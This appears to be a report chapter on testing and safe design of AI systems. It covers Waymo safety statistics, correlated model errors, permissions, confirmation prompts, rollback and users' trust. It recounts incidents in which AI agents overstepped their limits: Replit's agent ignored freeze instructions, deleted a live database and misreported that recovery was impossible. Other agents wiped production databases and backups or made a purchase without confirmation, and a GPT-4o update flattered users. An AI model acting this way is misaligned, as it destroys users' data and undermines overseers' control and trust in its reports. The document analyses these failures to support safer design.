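| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo takes the human rates from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in its operating areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for this correction. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

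The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes in which other drivers ran into Waymo's cars, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment instead of an expected 13, but this difference was not statistically significant.

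The rule of three helps readers interpret the results for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three cities because it had no serious crashes there.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/n) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 per million miles | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

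In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is far below the human rate, but in Austin it is only just below. In Atlanta, Waymo's true rate could be higher than the human rate, despite its perfect record.

Waymo's researchers had already drawn statistical conclusions about serious injuries at 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provided an outside check in *Rise of the machines*. They used Waymo's mileage but made their own comparison, reading crash reports that companies must file with the US government, from July 2021 to December 2024. Many reports described contact so slight that no ordinary driver would have called the police, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, a judgment they admit is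 subjective. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts the number of crashes behind Waymo's rate at 64, which implies a reduction of between 60% and 76% if the human rate is exact.

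The choice of comparison group has a large effect. Waymo's human benchmark includes 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 4.06 crashes of all severities in the IIHS study. The studies cover different years, and only Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and for the streets its cars use. Even so, their results for injury crashes are close. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in these crashes in the IIHS study. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had a slightly higher rate than human drivers, based on a small sample.

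Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the government reports for those years. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death shows only that the fatality rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate in the RAND report. The absence of deaths was therefore very weak evidence about fatal crashes, although the same miles were good evidence about common crashes.

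In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The finding applies to Waymo's cars in the places they have driven. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to.

### Assumptions that AI breaks

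The rule of three assumes independent trials, drawn from the same conditions as real use, with a constant failure rate. AI systems often violate all three assumptions.

Test cases are often related. Suppose the airline's 30,000 certificates come from 600 hospitals, 50 from each, and the software reads either all or none of a hospital's certificates correctly. The test then contains only 600 independent trials, and a perfect result supports a bound of 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 10,000. Similarly, running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 results, but they provide no evidence about a 27th kind of request.

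The inputs in the test may also differ from those in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability estimate applies to one environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into an estimate for another. Conditions can vary widely even within one service. In Waymo's data, the injury-crash rate for human drivers is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a million miles driven in Phoenix should count for less than a million in San Francisco.

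Attackers look for inputs that make a system fail, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. For example, a chatbot might give away a refund in response to one unusual sentence. That sentence might not appear in a million ordinary chats, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every time and share it with others. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, therefore treats protection against adversaries as a separate part of the evidence, covering everything from the training data to the systems around the AI.

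Dstl also advises testing again after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers need a long run without failures to know that a repair has done no harm. If the provider replaces the airline's model every two months, the airline handles about 1,700 claims between updates. Even if the model handled them all correctly, that would support a bound of only about 1 in 550. The airline could count evidence from the old version only if it had good reason to think that the new one behaves similarly.

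The number of uses also determines how low the failure rate has to be. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one failure a year for the airline, but 5,000 a day for Microsoft's 50 million daily health questions. Dstl therefore asks for more assurance as a system is deployed in more copies and operates for longer.

### Evidence beyond ordinary testing

Bayesian statistics can take earlier evidence into account. An observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as test results come in. One simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula treats the earlier evidence as equivalent to b failure-free hours and adds them to the t₀ failure-free hours of the new test. The chance of running another t hours without failure is then (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). If a system's earlier evidence is equivalent to 9,000 hours and it passes a new 1,000-hour test,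 it has an even chance of running the next 10,000 hours without failure.

Prior evidence helps if it is relevant, but it can't turn a short test into proof of extreme reliability. To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer would need a prior equivalent to 999,000 hours of testing, so almost all the support for the claim would come from the prior. A developer's good record adds less confidence than one might expect. If nothing is known beforehand about a method's success rate, ten successes in ten projects give the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) add that more evidence should usually increase confidence in a claimed failure rate, but will rarely remove all doubt. The advantage of the Bayesian method is that people using it must state how much of their confidence comes from the test and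 how much comes from their prior beliefs.

Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose one certificate in 100 is water-damaged. If the software reads 300 damaged certificates without an error, its failure rate on them is below 1%, so damage causes fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 claims overall. A random sample would need 30,000 certificates to support the same bound. But the calculation depends on knowing how common damage is, and it doesn't cover the other 99% of certificates. Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing more useful for finding software faults than for measuring reliability, because software has no simple equivalent of loading a bridge until it breaks. Dstl likewise says that a team that has found no failures probably hasn't looked hard enough.

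Simulation makes it easy to repeat rare and dangerous situations. A developer can have a simulated child run into the road a million times, varying the speed, light and weather, and compare two versions of the software on identical scenes. This can reveal faults and show whether a repair works in the simulator. But to estimate a failure rate on real roads, the developer must also know how often each scene occurs and whether the simulated child moves like a real one. If the simulation is wrong about either, a million runs repeat the same error and can't count as a million independent trials. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing, and expect uncertainty to remain even with both.

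Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program has a stated property. Unlike a test, it can cover every possible input, including those an attacker might choose. For example, the airline could place a small conventional program between the AI model and its claims database, then prove that the program never records a rejection without a staff member's approval, whatever the model produces. The proof would not show whether staff read the certificate before approving a rejection.

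Proving that the model reads certificates correctly is much harder, because nobody can write a formal definition of a correct reading for every smudge and style of handwriting. In the NASA paper *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only when engineers design the system for it, which is a good reason to put critical rules in a small separate component. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a proof leaves some doubt, because it may contain a mistake and because the formal description it relies on may not match the real product and its surroundings. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem but not the second.

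Staged release collects evidence from real use while limiting the number of people exposed to an unproven system. After 1,000 claims without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 claims would bring three failures on average, and the next 10,000 would bring 30. An organisation can use these figures to decide how fast to expand, provided that it can detect failures and that each one is tolerable. If a single failure could kill many people, even a small first stage may be too dangerous.

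Waymo expanded in this way, and its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The first stage has to rest on other evidence, so Waymo (2026) describes a formal safety review before its system goes onto public roads. Expansion eventually produced the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible to drive before release, but the cars were carrying paying passengers among other road users. Caution in the early stages does not remove the danger to those people. In 2018 an Uber vehicle still in development struck and killed a pedestrian, who had no say in whether the test was worth the risk.

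## Designing systems to fail safely

Testing can't rule out every failure, and Waymo's cars still crash after hundreds of millions of miles. Designers of AI systems therefore have to plan for failures in use. They can try to catch errors before they do harm, and limit the damage from any that nobody catches.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent. It completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, its success rate over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check after each step catches nine in ten errors and the agent repairs them before moving on, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

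The higher figure assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If false alarms led the agent to spoil one correct step in 200, its success rate would fall to about 55%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to explain why small gains per step matter so much on long tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. Real language models don't follow the formula exactly, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

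Early mistakes can cause later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that start with a wrong customer number or a missing filter, store the result, and reuse it as if it were correct. The finished work may be consistent and still be wrong. As tasks get longer, agents increasingly patch the latest problem instead of rechecking their early assumptions. Checks are therefore most useful right after a step, before other steps depend on its result.

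Current models still build up errors over long sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. In the coding tool Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in another coding tool, Codex CLI, so the software around a model can apparently reduce this build-up.

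That surrounding software is where engineers put most protections against failure. For the airline's refund agent, the main designs might work like this.

| Design | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention or handover | The agent's confidence is below a threshold | A member of staff answers the customer |
| Redundancy | A second checker disagrees with the agent | The reply waits until staff settle the matter |
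| Limits on actions | The agent attempts something outside its permissions | The booking system blocks it |
| Confirmation | The next step is hard to undo, such as a payment | The agent waits for a person's approval |
| Fallback | The agent is down or outside its operating range | Customers fill in a fixed refund form |
| Monitoring | Complaints per thousand replies pass a set limit | An engineer gets an alert |
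| Rollback | Engineers find that an update made the service worse | They restore the previous version |

### Handing over when unsure

An agent that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes but handles fewer cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it handles. Suppose the airline's agent receives 1,000 refund requests and reports its confidence in each answer.

| Confidence needed to answer | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Requests for staff |
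|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |
| 80% | 850 | 17 | 2% | 150 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 400 |

The 80% threshold prevents one wrong answer for every four or five requests that staff take over. Raising it to 95% sends another 250 requests to staff but prevents only 11 more wrong answers, or about one for every 23 requests. If a staff reply costs $5 and staff make no mistakes, the stricter threshold saves money only if a wrong answer costs the airline more than about $114.

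These gains depend on how well the system identifies the requests it is likely to get wrong, since handing over 150 requests at random would leave an error rate of about 5% on the other 850. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a similar result for systems in which a cheap model passes doubtful cases to a stronger one.

Handover also fails if too many requests arrive at once. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour and usually receive 200. If an emergency raises this to 900, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and a customer who asks at the end of the first hour waits two hours for a reply.

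On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog and added to congestion.

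According to a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) record of a March 2026 hearing, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (December 2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they can't tell what to do. That may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds on the routes that emergency vehicles need. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then have to free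 particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now gives the cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will also act without help in some situations the company used to consider doubtful. More remote staff would be another solution. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge it could handle.

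### Redundancy and shared errors

A second checker is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and each of two checkers misses 100 of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 errors, or 1%, get past both. But some errors may be hard for both checkers. If the second misses 60 of the 100 that the first missed, 6% get through.

For checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both miss is

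m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09r, so a joint miss rate of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, each of which judged whether claims were true. On average, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity, which reduced the figure to 9.1%. It fell because the verdicts were more accurate, while the errors remained just as correlated.

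Using models from different families helped little. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. The effect is small because, under the formula, lowering the correlation by 0.1 at miss rates of 10% reduces joint misses by only 0.9 percentage points. An airline choosing a second checker should therefore consider how accurate it is before considering who made it.

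More capable models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This differs from the 60% in the worked example, which is how often the second checker misses an error that the first has missed. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Joint failures could still become rarer as models improve, because each model makes fewer errors.

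Adding more models does not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. It gives about 2.2 votes for these nine judges. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

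A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

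Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Every model tested also failed on the same 12.7% of science questions without multiple-choice options. Some of these apparent failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key. The rest limit what redundancy can achieve, because neither voting among the models nor referring questions from one to another can produce a correct answer that none of them gives.

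Shared errors can get past a confidence threshold too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to hard science questions, and that each model usually repeated its answer when asked again. The sample had only 46 questions, but if an airline combined a confidence threshold with a second model, both checks could miss such an error.

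A checker that uses different information is more likely to catch such errors. A short conventional program could compare the name on a death certificate with the one on the claim form, or a refund amount with the fare paid. It would miss many problems, but a smudge that caused the language model to misread a document would not affect the program's arithmetic.

Testers can also find errors without an answer key by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Testers can't use this check to catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

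### Limits on permitted actions

Restricting an AI system's permissions can make an unwanted action impossible, whereas instructions only make it less likely. In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr told the agent to make no further changes and gave it eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes and deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies (SaaStr, 2025).

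No technical control enforced the warnings. SaaStr had not realised that development and live use shared a single database, and the agent had permission to delete it. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data anyway.

Fortune (July 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit responded by separating the development and live databases and restricting the agent to development by default. Its current documentation describes the same separation for published apps. The company also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a true freeze on changes.

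Limits on an action only work if they cover every way of taking it. In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. This took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (2026).

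The hosting company, Railway, published its own explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens for a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

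Tighter permissions also make an agent less useful, because an agent that can't change the live system can't repair it. The airline might let its agent issue refunds up to $200 and send larger requests to staff. This limits the loss from each mistake but not the total loss from many. A thousand wrong refunds of $150 would cost $150,000, so the airline also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

### Confirmation before irreversible steps

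Designers can make an agent stop and ask for approval before it takes actions that are useful but too dangerous to leave to the agent alone, such as deleting data, sending money or emailing a customer. The software has to enforce this step, because the agent may otherwise skip it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user.

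A person who approves an action also has to know what it will affect. On the night of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), Grigorev describes managing the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". The same setup ran DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Claude had advised keeping the two projects separate, but sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

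The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started creating duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded reasonable and let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, servers and network, along with the automatic backups.

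Grigorev had a chance to object, but the agent's message showed the command but not what it would delete. A better confirmation prompt would have listed the live database and the number of records in it. Grigorev, who accepts the blame, no longer lets the agent run commands, and now reads each plan and carries out any deletion manually. Checking every action this way would be too slow for an airline that handles thousands of refunds. People who see frequent prompts also learn to approve them without reading, so confirmation works best for a few serious actions.

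For other actions, a delay may work better. When someone deleted data through Railway's website, they had 48 hours to change their mind, but the route PocketOS's agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. With a delay, people only need to notice a mistake in time, not predict it. A delay can't help with a leaked document or a message that a customer has already read.

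### Fallback to a simpler system

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power often use safe modes, which take over when uncertainty passes a threshold. A safe mode usually does less than the normal system, but engineers understand it better. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

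A fallback can fail along with the main system if both depend on the same things. Suppose the airline's refund agent and its refund form are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, customers have neither for less than an hour a year. But if half of the agent's outages come from a fare database that the form also uses, customers have neither for at least 44 hours a year.

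Grigorev's backups had this weakness, because the command that deleted the database deleted them too. Amazon found a copy that customers could not see and, after 24 hours, restored it, including 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Grigorev now keeps extra backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. Without a test like this, an organisation may not find out that its fallback is broken until the fallback is needed.

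The fallback also needs to handle the range of cases it will receive and have enough capacity to process them. A fixed refund form may handle ordinary cancellations but have no option for a bereavement fare. If the airline has moved its claims staff to other work because the agent performed well, it may have nobody to process the forms.

### Monitoring and rollback

A system that keeps running but gives worse answers may not trigger a fallback, because the failure is harder to notice than an outage. OpenAI had such a failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

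OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update whose standard evaluations looked good and which a small group of users seemed to like. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped make the model too agreeable. The trial with users also relied partly on ratings of this kind. If people tend to approve of flattery, the trial was likely to favour the update because of the same flattery that made it harmful. Several other changes had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI suspects that they caused trouble together.

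OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to work out in advance how long such a restoration would take. OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

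Smaller declines in quality take longer to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces weeks of complaints to three changes in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another told the model to write less. The third contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several types of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

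Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. Engineers need about 2,900 graded tasks from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the same drop affects only a tenth of users, the overall rate falls by 0.3 points, and engineers need about 280,000 tasks from each period. They can avoid needing so many by checking groups of users separately, but only if they know which groups to compare.

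Anthropic reversed the changes to reasoning and length, and fixed the bug. For changes that could make the model less capable, it now plans broader tests, gradual releases and a waiting period to watch for problems. A gradual release makes it easier to compare the two versions because some users still have the old one, but it also delays improvements, including repairs.

Rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what the software has already done. If the airline's new agent gives wrong refund advice for three days, restoring the old one will stop the errors but won't help customers who have already bought tickets. To find and compensate them, the airline needs a record of each reply and of the version that produced it.

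## Why users' understanding affects safety

Wrong refund advice costs a customer money only if the customer acts on it. That depends on the customer's mental model, meaning their working beliefs about what a system does and when it errs. If an airline's AI agent gives two customers the same wrong advice about bereavement fares, the one who thinks the agent is often wrong about them will look up the rule before buying a ticket. The other, who thinks the agent can only repeat official policy, will buy the ticket and lose money.

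*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a simple mental model as a person's rule for deciding which inputs they trust the AI to handle correctly. People learn the rule from limited experience, so it is never perfect. If they trust the AI on a case it gets wrong, they base their decision on its error. If they distrust it on a case it gets right, they waste time or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

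### Relying too much or too little

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

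Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, and time pressure is another. A claims clerk with 200 files to finish by five o'clock may know that the software makes mistakes but have no time to look for them. People can also over-rely on a system without being careless. The tribunal found that Moffatt acted reasonably in accepting a wrong answer.

People can become less careful about monitoring a system when it is reliable. Parasuraman and Riley list reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. Suppose a clerk checks software's readings of 50 certificates a day. If the software misreads one in ten, the clerk sees about five errors a day and has good reason to keep looking for them. If it misreads one in 1,000, the clerk sees an error about once every 20 working days and may have stopped looking by then.

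Few people can study a system closely enough to predict when it will fail. Lee and See argue that when a system is too complex to understand fully in practice, trust guides how much people rely on it. That trust may come from a confident tone or a familiar brand, which have little to do with whether the next answer is right.

### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases, and a person working alone is right in a share h. The person accepts a share c of the AI's right outputs and a share w of its wrong ones, and decides alone after rejecting an output. The pair's accuracy is

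a × (c + (1 − c) × h) + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × h

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the person either accepts its answer or rejects it but still reaches the right answer. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the person rejects its answer and corrects the error.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, different habits would give these results over 10,000 claims.

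| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | AI errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 140 | 540 | 86% |
| 50% | 10% | 630 | 1,350 | 83% |
| 95% | 40% | 420 | 135 | 93% |
| 100% | 0% | 700 | 0 | 97% |

A person who accepts 80% of both right and wrong outputs makes the result less accurate than the AI alone. Of the outputs the person rejects, 90% were right, but only 70% of the replacements are. Asking the person to be more sceptical would lower accuracy further, because they can't tell which outputs are wrong.

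A person who accepts half of the AI's right outputs and a tenth of its wrong ones is good at spotting errors, but this pair of person and AI still does worst because the person also rejects thousands of good answers. A person who accepts 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones lets more errors through, but the pair's accuracy rises to about 93%.

These figures assume that the person is as accurate on the AI's errors as on everything else. But some cases, such as a smudged certificate, are hard for both. Suppose the person is right on only 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong and about 74% of the others, which still gives an overall rate of 70%. The pair that scored 93% would then score 90.7%, hardly better than the AI alone. The calculation also counts all errors equally. A life insurer that fears wrong payments far more than delays might reasonably prefer the suspicious clerk to the more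 accurate one.

### Updates that break expectations

A user's mental model of an AI can become false when the provider changes the system. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Among 1,000 patients, the AI's errors fall from 50 to 20. But if the doctor used to catch 40 of the 50 and now catches none of the 20, the errors that affect patients double from 10 to 20.

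To test this, the researchers built a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

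After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, its errors stayed on the same kind of object. For another, the update removed errors without adding new ones, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. Workers in this group did worse than they would have with no update, while updates without new errors improved results.

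Under these payments, a better AI could lower earnings. Before the update, a worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would accept 80% of its answers, all of them right, and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the updated Marvin failed only on objects it used to get right, and the worker kept accepting its answers in the same cases as before, the worker would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones per 100 objects. Average earnings would fall to 0.2 cents per object, then rise to 3.4 cents once the worker learned the new pattern.

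Bansal and colleagues also measured how often retraining introduces new errors. They trained models on 200 examples, then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second model got right between 40% and 76% of the cases the first had got right, depending on the task and type of model. Penalizing new errors during training raised this share, at first with little loss of performance.

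These were small models from 2019, and few commercial updates involve 25 times as much data, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The game was also easier for users than most real work, because they learned after every object whether Marvin had been right, while the doctor would have to wait up to 30 days to find out.

Systems that keep learning after release pose the same problem continuously. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for UK defence teams, summarises an argument by Roff and Danks (2018) about autonomous weapons. They think trust based on predictable behaviour may suit simple tools, but operators of adaptive systems also need to understand the system's dispositions. Memorising a list of past errors would be of limited use to these operators, because the system may behave differently on its next mission.

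### What people think models know

Chatbot users usually see only the chatbot's words and must guess from them how likely each answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these guesses with the models' internal probabilities. The 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects from high-school to professional level, and others were trivia.

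With the models' ordinary explanations, participants generally thought the answers more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the scores were:

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
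| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that participants did not receive. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors than those who saw only a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

The amount of overconfidence in this study may not apply to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who had seen chatbots do well on easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. Participants' difficulty telling correct answers from incorrect ones is harder to explain this way, because that skill doesn't depend on guessing the overall success rate.

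The researchers next had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. They then selected participants' responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In those responses, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this using responses they had already collected, so a product that worded every answer this way might have a different effect.

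However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and in 82% of cases they gave the same answer as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person has a better alternative, such as an expert to ask or time to look it up. The researchers did not allow participants to look up answers to the trivia questions.

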